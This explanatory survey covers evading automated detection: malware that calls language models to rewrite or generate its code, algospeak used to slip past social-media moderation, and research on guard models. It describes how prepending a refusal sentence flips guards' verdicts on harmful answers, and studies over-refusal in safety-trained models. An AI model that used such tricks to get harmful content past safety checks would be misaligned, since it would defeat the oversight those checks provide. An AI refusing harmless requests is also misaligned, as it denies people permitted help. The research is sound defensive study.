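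Attackers can test their code against Kizzle's signatures, just as they can with handwritten ones. The signatures are also still brittle. Many contained the filler the packer was using that day, so a small change to the packer could require a new signature. Kizzle's advantage is that it can generate one within hours, which makes D smaller in the formula above but doesn't change A.

Evading the comparison of inner code is harder because attackers can't submit a file and see the result. They would have to rewrite the core of their kit, release it and wait to see whether a signature appeared. Stock and colleagues suggest that a defender could also keep some signatures on a server, where attackers couldn't examine them, but didn't build this.

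The Kizzle paper names a development that would undermine its whole approach. Mathias Payer had shown in 2014 that software could automatically rewrite program files, changing the code but not its function. If exploit kit authors did this to their inner code, Kizzle would have much less to recognise.

### Watching what a program does

Behaviour-based detection avoids part of this problem by looking at what a program does when it runs. Ransomware, for example, usually has to encrypt a victim's files before its operators can demand money for them, however often they rewrite the code. A security product can watch for programs that quickly change many files, delete backups or turn off security software. It can also run a suspicious file in a sandbox, an isolated system where the file can do no harm, and record what happens.

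Watching what a program does takes more time than searching a file for a string, and a product that watches programs on the user's computer has to stop malicious ones before they do much damage. Malware can also behave innocently when it detects that someone is watching, much as the exploit kits stopped when they found antivirus software. Some legitimate programs also behave like malware. Backup software, for example, reads and rewrites large numbers of files, as ransomware does.

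Security products therefore combine several methods. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), a report from Palo Alto Networks' security research team, describes how the company's products handled a fake recipe application called Recipe Lister, which appeared at more than 50 organisations. The installer's digital certificate made it look legitimate, so the first check of the file raised no alarm. The file was still suspicious because hardly any other software in the organisations came from the same signer, and because its bytes looked almost perfectly random, which suggested packing or encryption. The product blocked the file after a sandbox run led to a final classification of it as malicious.

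Both clues describe the file and its origin, though Unit 42 counts them as behavioural. An attacker could change either one without changing what the program does. Randomness is still a useful clue, because packing hides the code that a signature would match but makes the file look random. Compressed legitimate software looks random too, so randomness alone doesn't show that a file is malicious.

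### Malware that calls a language model

Older polymorphic malware mostly changed its packing. A language model can also rewrite the code inside, the change that Stock and colleagues feared. Since November 2025, threat-intelligence teams have reported several attempts to use models for this or related purposes.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes the clearest example, PROMPTFLUX, a program that requests code from Google's Gemini model to help it avoid antivirus software. One version prompted the model to rewrite the program's entire source code every hour. But in a sample that Google examined, its developer had disabled the function that would have replaced the old code. Google judged that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing and couldn't yet break into a victim's network or device.

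The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes HONESTCUE, malware that uses Gemini to write code for downloading and starting further malware, but does not rewrite its own code. It runs the generated code in memory without saving it to disk, where a scanner might find it. Google thinks HONESTCUE was probably a proof of concept by one person or a small group. All the samples on VirusTotal came from a single submitter, who made small changes from one to the next and may have been testing them against antivirus engines. If so, the submitter was following the same cycle of testing and changing code that exploit kit authors followed in 2014.

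Malware used in real attacks relies on models in other ways. PROMPTSTEAL, which a Russian state-backed group used against Ukraine, queries a model for commands to collect documents and system information, but doesn't rewrite itself. Two other programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, contain harmless filler that a model probably wrote in advance. The May 2026 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that suspected Russian attackers used both against Ukrainian organisations. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 separate places, apparently to make the script look like routine administration, much as spammers padded their messages with innocent words. CANFAIL contains comments from the model explaining which blocks of code the program doesn't use.

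| Malware | What the language model does | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's own code | In testing |
| HONESTCUE | Writes code for the next stage of the attack | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands that collect data | Used against Ukraine |
| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Wrote filler code in advance | Used against Ukrainian organisations |

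Early reports can also mislabel research as crime. Google's list for 2025 included PromptLock, ransomware that uses a model to write its scripts. The security company ESET at first took it for an active threat, but it came from researchers at New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*.

Calling a model at run time has drawbacks for an attacker. The malware has to connect to the model, and a defender can look for that connection. If it uses a commercial service, the provider can cut it off, as Google did with the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX. The PROMPTFLUX version that rewrote itself hourly also had to pass its access key and instructions to each new copy. Unless the model disguised those too, they would stay constant and a signature could match them.

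#### How much of it reaches victims

Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with a connection to AI, including ordinary malware that merely used an AI company's name. Only 12 had appeared outside of tests on computers running its endpoint security product. The product raised alerts for all 12, and none required a new method of detection. At least seven were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that its developers probably wrote with help from a model. They built those versions within six days in January 2025. Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the 12 as rewriting itself.

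These numbers are reassuring, but they are weak evidence about self-rewriting malware. The endpoint data ended in June 2025, the month Google identified PROMPTFLUX. Unit 42 also searched by hash, which finds only exact copies. A program that rewrote itself for every victim would have a new hash each time, so the search would miss every copy except the one in the collection.

Counts from malware collections, by contrast, can include files that were never used in attacks. Arctic Wolf, another security company, found more than 22,000 files that matched its patterns for AI-related malware between February 2025 and February 2026. The files came from repositories, where researchers upload their own experiments and companies upload test samples, so the figure doesn't measure attacks.

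An attacker can also have a chatbot write a new program for each victim beforehand, without building a model into the malware. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes one such program, which the security company Huntress found in an intrusion on June 3, 2026. The script listed the users, computers and groups on the victim's network. It had a placeholder where the server's name should have been, several backup methods for the same task, and the title "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED" ("AD" is Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a network's users and computers).

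Because the script was a one-off, no antivirus company could have had a signature for it. The rest of the intrusion was familiar. The attacker logged in with stolen credentials, put tools in a common Windows folder, ran the script and took data out with legitimate cloud software. A defender could have looked for an account that suddenly listed everyone on the network, whatever script it used.

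## How social media users respell banned words

People who respell a word on social media usually want to be understood by others who share an interest with them, and often want a reply. Those readers have to be able to make out the new spelling and, if it is a hashtag, know it well enough to search for it. A spammer, by contrast, writes to strangers and needs only a few of them to buy something.

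### Instagram's restricted hashtags

In February 2012, the Huffington Post published an exposé of blogs that promoted eating disorders. By May, Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr had announced measures against such material. Instagram users add hashtags, which are labels such as #cooking, to their posts so that others can find them. Instagram blocked the search results for some hashtags and displayed a warning before the results for others.

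*Thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) studied the aftermath using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. It found nearly 700 nonstandard spellings of 17 restricted tags, an average of about 40 per tag. The paper's title is one of them, a respelling of #thighgap. The spellings became more complex over time. This method can find a respelling, but not a new tag that shares no letters with the old one.

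Groups that used the respelled tags showed 15% to 30% more participation and support for eating disorders. The other tags on their posts also contained more toxic language and more references to self-harm and distress.

The study doesn't prove that the restrictions made these groups more active and more extreme, because Instagram didn't pick the tags at random and nobody knows what would have happened without the restrictions. Instagram was also growing quickly in those years, and a tag that more people use will collect more odd spellings whether or not anyone restricts it.

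The higher engagement could also come from a change in who was posting. Suppose half of a tag's users are committed members whose posts get 30 likes each, and the other half are casual users whose posts get 20. The average is 25. Instagram then restricts the tag, the casual users lose interest and the committed members move to a respelling. Posts with the new tag average 30 likes, 20% more than before, even though no one's posts have become more popular. The average post would probably look more extreme too. This is much like selection pressure, but on people rather than messages. If this is what happened, the restriction may have done some good by putting off the casual users. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after the change, and compare them with users of similar tags that Instagram didn't restrict.

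### Posts without hashtags

Counting hashtags also misses a lot of material. In *Beyond the hashtag*, Gerrard (2018) looked for posts about eating disorders without searching for tags. Instagram restricted searches for the tags, but not for accounts with the same words in their names or profiles, so Gerrard searched for those accounts, found 96, and read posts from the 74 that were public. On Tumblr, Gerrard followed topics related to eating disorders and took 20 posts from each of 50 blogs.

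| Platform | Posts | Posts with a hashtag |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 1,612 | 561 (35%) |
| Tumblr | 1,000 | 218 (22%) |
| **Both** | 2,612 | 779 (30%) |

Counting only tagged posts would have missed 70% of this collection. The share could be quite different elsewhere, since the accounts weren't a random sample and people who name the subject in their profile have less need to tag it. Many people also leave off hashtags for no particular reason, so an untagged post isn't necessarily an attempt to avoid moderation. But some of these users clearly had moderators in mind, since they announced backup accounts in case they lost the main one or wrote "not-pro-anything" in their profiles.

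The platforms' own recommendations made hashtags even less necessary. When Gerrard followed the topic "bulimia", Tumblr displayed an offer of support and, below it, an automated message: "All the best things about bulimia will automatically show up on your dashboard". Tumblr then emailed Gerrard posts about bulimia too, and restricting a search term does little for users who already receive such posts without searching.

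### Algospeak on TikTok

Algospeak is coded vocabulary that people use to avoid automated moderation. TikTok users write "seggs" for "sex", "unalive" for "kill", and "le dollar bean" (from the spelling "le$bean") for "lesbian".

In interviews in June and July 2022, nineteen TikTok creators explained why they respell words. Many made videos about sex education, race or LGBTQ issues, and they complained that TikTok removed or hid videos that broke none of its rules. One, who taught people about sexual assault, said that TikTok had taken down a video for harassment because the word "harassment" appeared in it. Videos with the word partly censored stayed up. Another said that TikTok had suppressed a video on LGBTQ issues ten times before letting it through. Several also saw openly racist or sexually explicit videos stay online.

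Most of the nineteen users thought TikTok searched for keywords in captions, hashtags and on-screen text, and one suspected a secret "list of unapproved words". Some believed it also checked the audio, so they whispered certain words or used gestures.

The creators had worked much of this out by trial and error, which is not very reliable because a video can disappear over a word, an image, a complaint from another user or a human moderator's mistake. A creator who respells a word and sees the video stay up doesn't learn whether it would have stayed up with the plain spelling. People can therefore go on respelling words that no filter blocks. One creator who spoke openly about abortion rights was surprised that others used code for the subject, and doubted that TikTok was checking for it.

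The interviewers chose people because they used algospeak, so the interviews can't show how common it is. The interviews also record only the creators' side, so they can't show how often TikTok removes legitimate videos.

### How common it is and how it spreads

Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, studied 200,913 videos from 96 YouTube channels that retell film plots in Chinese. About 80% of the creators altered words in their captions by replacing Chinese characters with Latin letters. Zhao built a dictionary of 2,067 such alterations with the help of a language model and checked them by hand. Zhao did not count other kinds of disguise, so the true share may be higher. But films contain a lot of violence and sex, so people who make other kinds of videos, such as pet videos, probably have less reason to alter words.

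The creators often altered words about violence and crime. They also altered "first" and "most", apparently because Chinese advertising law forbids absolute claims. One creator disguised the word for "elf" in a caption. In videos with a built-in advertisement, creators altered fewer words overall, but more words on a few topics that carry explicit warnings.

Zhao argues that users' beliefs about moderation matter more than what platforms actually moderate. The "elf" caption fits this argument. So does the appearance of the disguised words on YouTube, although most of the channels also operated on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and probably reused the same captions. But the evidence is indirect, because Zhao inferred which words were sensitive from two commercial text checkers, not from Douyin's own filter.

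Coded wording is much rarer in some other places. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, read 5,391 Chinese-language reviews of American restaurants on Google Maps and found it in only 19, or 0.35%. (In Chinese, "not tasty" spoken quickly sounds like "newspaper eat".) Bouzoubaa, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *From #Dr00gtiktok to #harmreduction*, found that TikTok hashtags about drugs mostly reflected communities concerned with recovery and support, not widespread evasion. They studied publicly visible posts, so anything TikTok had removed was missing.

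In WILL's radio interview *From cool to selfie to slay*, the linguist Adam Aleksic traces "unalive" from a 2013 Spider-Man meme, through a 2018 meme about the game Roblox, to people discussing mental health on TikTok. The word had reached schools by 2025. In Nation's *Algospeak: how algorithms are transforming the way we communicate* (2025), Aleksic mentions children's essays in which Hamlet contemplates "unaliving" himself.

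Wang, Underwood and Sun (2026) report in *From Utterances to Networks* that slang on Reddit spreads more easily through users who link different communities, while dense connections within a group hinder its spread. They studied slang in general, not algospeak, which is wording meant to avoid a filter. If algospeak follows the same pattern, a coded word spreads best through people who talk to outsiders, which also makes the word harder to hide from moderators.

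### Whether language models understand it

Unlike a word list, a language model may recognize "seggs" from its training or infer the meaning from the sentence. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, tested this on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. They deliberately included many posts likely to contain coded language, and 44.8% of the sample did. A program that always answered "not coded" would have been right about 55% of the time.

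| Method | Correct without a guide | Correct with a guide to types of code |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier based on words | 68.1% | – |
| Classifier based on runs of characters | 68.4% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 82.8% |

The researchers tested the two classifiers on posts whose search keywords hadn't appeared in their training examples, which simulates a new respelling reasonably well. The language models may have had an advantage, because popular algospeak appears often in the web text they were trained on.

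Altered spellings were the easiest of the common types to spot. Without the guide, GPT-5.4 caught 80% of the posts that contained them, compared with 65% for words that sounded like the original and 56% for ordinary words or signs with a new agreed meaning. The guide raised these figures to 94%, 76% and 71%.

Models did worse in Chinese. On 800 of the Google Maps reviews, about half of them coded, GPT-5.4 was right 58% of the time without the guide and 70% with it, though Sonnet 4.6 reached 81%. These numbers measure only whether a model notices a code. A sex educator and a pornographer may both write "seggs", and Firoozfar and colleagues warn against automatically removing posts just because they contain a code.

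### Readability as a limit

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, express the tradeoff between evasion and readability as a product. Someone who wants to reach as many people as possible will choose the amount of disguise, d, that maximises

U(d) × (1 − D(d))

where U(d) is the share of readers who understand the message and D(d) is the probability that the filter catches it. In terms of the earlier model of evasion cost, the lost readers are the main cost.

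Suppose someone can disguise up to four words in a post, with the following invented results:

| Words disguised | Caught by filter | Strangers who understand | Strangers reached | Group members who understand | Group members reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 100% | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 1 | 60% | 90% | 36% | 98% | 39% |
| 2 | 30% | 70% | 49% | 96% | 67% |
| 3 | 15% | 40% | 34% | 92% | 78% |
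| 4 | 5% | 15% | 14% | 72% | 68% |

Disguising two words works best for reaching strangers, and disguising three works best for reaching a group that shares the code. People writing for a close group can therefore depart further from ordinary spelling than people who want a large audience.

Fillies and colleagues tested the tradeoff with 20 false statements about COVID-19, which they disguised in seven ways and at five levels. They had seven language models judge whether each statement was misinformation and, separately, recover the original words. Replacing letters with numbers or similar characters did little to hide a statement. Even at the highest level of this disguise, GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model, flagged more than 80% of the statements.

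Code words hid the statements much better, but they also made them harder for the models to understand. It took about 2.7 code words to get half of the statements past GPT-4o-mini (an appendix gives 3.7), but after just one, it could recover the original in only 40% of cases. All seven models lost the meaning of the code words before they stopped recognising the statements as misinformation, presumably because they could still tell from the rest of the sentence. The study didn't test people, though, and those who already know a code wouldn't have to guess its meaning.

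Users can't respell a hashtag as freely as a word in a sentence. Readers can often decode a spelling they have never seen, but they can't search for it, so users who want to find each other through a tag have to settle on a limited number of spellings. The earlier example had 4,096 readable ways to write "coupon", while the Instagram users had about 40 spellings per tag, and all of them together would easily fit on an ordinary blocklist.

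Moderators can learn these spellings in the same places new members do. Several of the TikTok creators said they needed new spellings after the filter began detecting "seggs" and similar words. Researchers also collect the spellings, and *A New Semantic Artifact Based Framework for Studying and Documenting Algospeak* (2026) includes a lexicon that covers several languages.

Platforms can't always block a code word, even when they know it. TikTok users write "corn" for "porn", and a filter that blocked "corn" would also remove many recipes. Other codes rely on context and need no fixed form. In an interview with the University of Illinois, a linguist describes TikTok users who avoid the word "white" when talking about white people and instead refer to a "blank google doc" or "8.5x11", the size of a sheet of American office paper. Readers can get the joke the first time they see it, and users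 have many other white objects to choose from.

Coded wording also causes problems for people with good reasons to use it. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms* (2024) points out that it can make advice on reducing the harm from drugs less clear and harder to find for the people who need it. Once a filter starts catching a coded term, users have to change it again. Human moderators can be more flexible. *Exploring Mental Health Content Moderation and Well-Being Tools on Social Media Platforms* (2025) found that coded terms got past moderation on TikTok, Tumblr and Instagram. One also appeared on Tellmi, a mental health platform with human moderators, but they had accepted the word, and the posts that used it were harmless.

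## How guard models and refusal training come to depend on single words

A guard model learns from examples labelled safe or unsafe rather than from a written list of words. Its developers hope it will learn what makes text harmful, but if a word nearly always appears with the same label in training, the model can classify most examples containing that word correctly by relying on the word itself. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. Language models trained to refuse harmful requests can also learn shortcuts, and may then show over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

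### How training produces a shortcut

Training adjusts a guard's weights to reduce a number called the loss. For a guard with two labels, the loss on one example is usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the guard gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.01 when p is 99% and 0.69 when p is 50%.

Suppose a training set contains 500 harmful and 500 harmless answers, and the word "sorry" appears in 490 of the harmless answers and none of the harmful ones. A guard that had learned nothing would give each label 50%, for an average loss of 0.69. A guard that relied only on "sorry" could reduce the average loss to about 0.05 by giving every answer with the word a 100% chance of being harmless and each of the other 510 answers a 98% chance of being harmful.

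The word "sorry" alone removes 93% of the loss, so everything else the guard could learn about harm can remove at most the remaining 7%. A guard that passes any answer containing "sorry" would also pass harmful answers that contain it, but the training set has none, so the mistake never adds to the loss.

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) say a model can rely on a surface feature when that feature has much higher mutual information with the label than the writer's intent does. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. Taken literally, this condition can't be met if the labels are correct, because intent then predicts the label perfectly. For a model to rely on the surface feature, the feature only has to predict the label almost as well as intent does and be easier to learn.

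Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, blame the way developers train most guards, which is to predict a single verdict. Nothing in that task requires the guard to account for the rest of the text. When they revealed a request about credit card details to several guards a little at a time, the phrase "credit card details" dominated the verdict, and moving it within the request could reverse the outcome. They trained their own guard to reconstruct hidden parts of the text, once on the assumption that the text is safe and once on the assumption that it is unsafe. It then compares the two results:

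score = ln P(text | unsafe) − ln P(text | safe)

The guard labels a text "unsafe" when its score is positive. Every word contributes to the score, which should make it harder for one phrase to determine the label. The guard had the best average rank across seven safety tests, even though some rivals used stronger underlying models.

### Words that predict the label

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, searched for potential shortcuts in the training data of WildGuard, a widely used open guard model. They gave each word a score for each label:

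P(word and label) × ln(P(label | word) / P(label))

The score is high for words that are both common and informative. Suppose half of all prompts are safe. A word that appears in 20% of prompts, 90% of them safe, scores 0.18 × ln(1.8), or about 0.11. A word that appears in 0.1% of prompts, all of them safe, scores only about 0.0007.

The top five tokens for the "safe" label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Safe prompts in the data were mostly questions, while harmful ones tended to be commands, such as a request to write a blog post shaming a teenager. Language models had generated much of this data, and they tend to repeat the same patterns.

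To see whether guards relied on such words, the researchers combined up to 100 harm-associated words into meaningless strings. WildGuard and another guard, NemoGuard, generally rejected more of the strings as they got longer. The researchers also added up to 100 safe-associated words to 683 harmful prompts. This raised the number of prompts NemoGuard accepted from about 40 to as many as 135, while WildGuard accepted at most 20, or 3%.

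A guard that relies less on harm-associated words also misses more harmful prompts. Tasawong and colleagues ran WildGuard on each prompt with the words shuffled, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys most of the meaning, and subtracted some of that result from the normal one. At the strongest setting for harm-associated words, the share of WildGuard's alarms that were correct rose from 69.2% to 75.0%, but the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 93.6% to 86.3%. It caught fewer because these words are often a good clue that a prompt is harmful.

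### Harmful answers with a refusal in them

*When Refusal Looks Safe*, published in August 2026, follows one shortcut from the training data to its effect on the guard. A guard that checks a model's answers needs to see both harmless and harmful answers to harmful prompts. Developers often get the harmless ones from a safety-trained model, which usually refuses, and the harmful ones from a model without safety training, which usually doesn't. WildGuard's training set contains 21,286 answers to harmful prompts:

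| Type of answer | Labelled harmless | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 10,651 | 0 |
| Other | 2,294 | 8,341 |

In GR-Train, the training set for a guard model called GuardReasoner, 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". An answer can begin with a refusal and then give harmful instructions, but the training data for these guards included few or no such answers.

The researchers added a sentence of refusal to the beginning of 282 harmful answers and changed nothing else. They tried three such sentences on each answer and counted how often at least one changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. For comparison, they did the same with three sentences that refused nothing, including "The capital of France is Paris."

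| Guard (billions of weights) | Flipped by a refusal | Flipped by a control sentence | Flipped by a refusal after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7) | 37.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| GuardReasoner (1) | 21.7% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| GuardReasoner (8) | 16.0% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1) | 18.1% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8) | 6.4% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6) | 8.9% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard (8) | 6.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
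| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 (8) | 5.6% | 5.3% | – |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning (4) | 4.9% | 3.6% | – |

The percentages understate the effect on WildGuard because they include answers it had already missed. It originally caught 190 of the 282 harmful answers, and a refusal reversed about 106 of those verdicts, more than half. On a second test set, a refusal at the end of the answer flipped 59.4% of its verdicts.

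The two Nemotron guards, at the bottom of the table, were barely more sensitive to refusals than to the control sentences. Their training data came from Aegis2, whose developers had added 5,200 harmless answers written by a language model. Some were refusals, while others explained the danger, offered different help or changed the subject. This suggests that varied training data helps, but the evidence comes from only two guards, which also differ from the others in ways besides their data. In each of the three families with two sizes, the smaller guard was more vulnerable on average, by about 6 to 7 percentage points.

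WildGuard's shortcut depends on more than a single word. An apology alone flipped 7.1% of its verdicts, an apology with the start of a refusal flipped 16.0%, and the complete sentence flipped 37.7%. A fragment of the same sentence without the refusal flipped none. WildGuard had apparently learned to recognise refusals quite well and treated them as evidence that the whole answer was harmless.

#### Switching off part of the guard

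The repair in the table's last column removes parts of the guard without retraining the rest. The guard's attention heads, which move information between words, and its neurons each get an on-off switch. A program then searches for a setting in which the parts left on give the correct verdicts and the parts turned off would, on their own, reproduce the mistaken ones. For each guard, the search needed at most 300 examples of the mistake and 150 ordinary answers.

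Across the seven repaired guards, the average share of flipped verdicts fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. Accuracy on ordinary answers hardly changed: the average F1 score went from 75.26 to 74.96. The repair also mostly worked when the refusal came in the middle or at the end of an answer, although the program had only used examples with the refusal at the beginning. The guards still recognised real refusals about as well as before.

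GuardReasoner improved least. The main tests used the same three refusal sentences as the repair, so they don't show how a repaired guard would perform against an attacker who kept trying new sentences.

### Harmless wording in harmful training examples

A guard classifies someone else's text, but a safety-trained language model also has to either answer or refuse. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal to the harmless parts of the harmful requests used in training. In one example, a user asks for help creating a fake testimonial video with actors posing as genuine customers. The training data pairs a refusal with the whole request, including harmless phrases such as "Can you help me" and "create a video".

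The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and called the harmless remainder a refusal trigger. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. They then reworded each trigger at three levels. Level 1 kept all the content, level 2 could drop one detail, and level 3 could drop any number.

They tested these on a version of Llama 3 with its original safety training removed. The middle column below is for a model trained with 20% of the weight on refusing harmful requests and 80% on answering ordinary ones.

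| Harmless request | Refused before training | Refused after mixed training | Refused after training only on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

Refusals fell as the requests moved further from the training data, but rewording them without changing their content made almost no difference. The model seems to have learned to refuse requests about certain objects and activities rather than requests containing particular words. This is still a shortcut, because it leads the model to refuse harmless requests, such as how to open a filing cabinet.

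Xue and colleagues also trained another model, Llama 2, only on refusals and examined its internal representations of requests from a separate test set. The harmless requests it refused were more similar to the triggers than the ones it answered. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove that the similarity caused the refusals.

#### A small set of matched examples

If the problem is that certain harmless content appears in the training data only alongside refusals, developers can add examples in which the same content gets a normal answer. The researchers wrote 248 such examples and, again using the modified Llama 3, compared them with about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers.

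| Test | Before safety training | Refusals plus Alpaca | Refusals plus 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database questions refused | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Harmless but alarming requests refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful requests answered | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched examples worked much better than the Alpaca version with about a ninetieth of the data, but led to more harmful answers. Over-refusal was still well above its starting level on three of the four harmless tests. The Alpaca version is also easy to beat, because it refused 96% of school maths problems and no company would release a chatbot that did that. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which is itself a surface-pattern filter and would miss refusals worded differently.

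#### Words and positions in attack data

Developers also train models to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that a model will read. Li and colleagues tested two such training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on versions of Llama 3 and Mistral. Adding a single word common in attacks, such as "override", to a harmless prompt raised false refusals by up to 50%. Ordinary technical terms of similar length had no such effect.

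A word's place in the prompt can also matter. When the researchers put two harmless exam questions in one prompt, Llama 3 with StruQ refused the first 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Before the StruQ training, the rates were 0.5% and 4%. Attack examples often put the malicious instruction at the end, so the model had learned to treat the end of a prompt as suspicious. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes a similar reliance on keywords and warns that such training can make a model catch fewer attacks and block far more harmless requests.

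### Measuring the effect of one word

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita measured how much single words affect refusal in eight open models with up to 27 billion weights in *Which Words a Model Fears* (November 2026). They say a model "fears" a word if the word makes it more likely to refuse.

In one experiment, adding an unrelated alarming word to the end of 130 prompts raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points in the least sensitive model and 49 in the most sensitive. But these were harmful prompts that the models sometimes answered, so many of the extra refusals were arguably correct. A smaller test used 20 harmless prompts that one of the models, Qwen3.5-4B, almost never refused. Adding one of ten highly alarming words, mostly sexual terms and slurs, raised refusals by 37 points compared with neutral words.

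In almost all of those refusals (98.6%), the models treated the added word as part of the request. That reading is understandable when a message ends in a sexual term, and a person might hesitate too. In a separate chat, though, the models could often identify the inserted word as out of place.

#### Replacing a word with a synonym

The second experiment avoids this difficulty by replacing a word instead of adding one. The researchers took harmless prompts that a model refused and swapped one important word for a less alarming synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed them by 2 points at most.

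A synonym can change the request as well as its tone. One independent language model judged that only 61% of the edited prompts kept the original request, and a second accepted 79%. Among the prompts that the first judge accepted, refusals fell by 2 to 16 percentage points. Changes in meaning therefore probably caused some of the original effect, but a good part of it remained when the meaning stayed the same. No humans checked the substitutions.

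A similar edit to harmful prompts lowered the refusal rate by 8 to 23 percentage points. The share of answers that were harmful rose by at most 4 points, so many of the prompts that were no longer refused still didn't produce harmful answers.

#### Finding a direction inside the model

The researchers also wanted to predict a word's effect without collecting many answers for each one. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called hidden states. The researchers recorded these states just before the model began its answer, where earlier research suggests much of the decision to refuse takes place.

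They appended 24 alarming words, one at a time, to each of 96 prompts, then repeated this with 24 neutral words of similar length. "Bomb", for example, was paired with "garden". For each prompt and pair, they subtracted the neutral hidden state from the alarming one:

D = h(prompt + alarming word) − h(prompt + neutral word)

The subtraction cancels what the two versions share, including the prompt and the oddity of an extra word at the end. Averaging D over all prompts and pairs gives the direction in which alarming words tend to move the hidden state.

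If each hidden state had only two numbers, three differences might be (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0). Their average is (2, 0), so the direction runs along the first number. A new word that changes the state by (1.5, 3) scores 1.5, because the larger change in the second number doesn't count.

The researchers tested the direction on new prompts with new words to check that it wasn't peculiar to the examples used to find it. The alarming word moved the hidden state the expected way in 95% of cases. They also added a large step along the direction to the hidden states of prompts with no alarming word. This raised refusals by 4 to 39 points, while steps of the same size in random directions had little effect. The direction therefore has a causal effect on refusal.

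Zhang and colleagues then scored 71,583 words for Qwen3.5-4B and ran smaller tests of the same kind on the other models. The scores predicted fairly well how new words would affect refusals, but the rankings differed between models, and only 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight. The top words would also be hard to guess, since words the researchers had expected to be reassuring didn't lower refusals. The researchers note that they didn't compare models before and after safety training, so they can't say whether the training created this sensitivity.

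#### Detectors that read hidden states

Some developers hope to avoid the problem by using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states instead of its text. But probes can also learn shortcuts from their training examples. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes were 99% to 100% accurate on standard sets of malicious prompts, but only 18% to 37% accurate on versions designed to control for typical phrasing and vocabulary.

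*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger failure, in which the probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed telltale words. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5, so the probes were ranking most pairs the wrong way round.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes clearly beat keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat it, but lost much of that advantage on an independent set. On that set, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

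### When rewording makes little difference

An agent is a language model that can act, for example by sending email or making payments, and an agent guard checks each action before it happens. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (October 2026) tested whether such guards depend on how the user words the request. They took 1,220 recorded steps from tasks such as banking and travel and changed only the user's request, leaving the agent's actions and everything it had read the same.

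The researchers wrote six English rewordings of each request, including a terse one, a polite one and one with typing errors, and translated the request into up to five languages. Because some guards change their verdicts at random, the researchers also made a version that differed only in a few spaces and subtracted the share of verdicts that this changed.

| Guard | Extra verdicts changed by rewording | Extra verdicts changed by translation |
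|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 3.5 points | 7.7 points |
| AgentDoG | 1.8 points | 4.3 points |
| TS-Guard | 1.4 points | 3.4 points |
| Safiron | 1.3 points | 2.9 points |

These four, all built to check agents, were the most sensitive of the 19 guards. Among general-purpose models acting as guards, rewording changed at most 1.4 percentage points more verdicts than random variation did. Translation usually had a larger effect, especially on small models and in less widely used languages. ShieldAgent gave a different verdict on 12.1% of steps when the request was in Swahili, before correcting for random variation.

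The changes were very uneven. In one task, finding a hotel in Paris, TS-Guard normally blocked 12% of the steps, but it blocked 92% when the request was in Turkish. Mid-sized open models tended to block more harmless actions after translation, while some small ones missed more attacks, and neither problem would have shown up in an English-only test.

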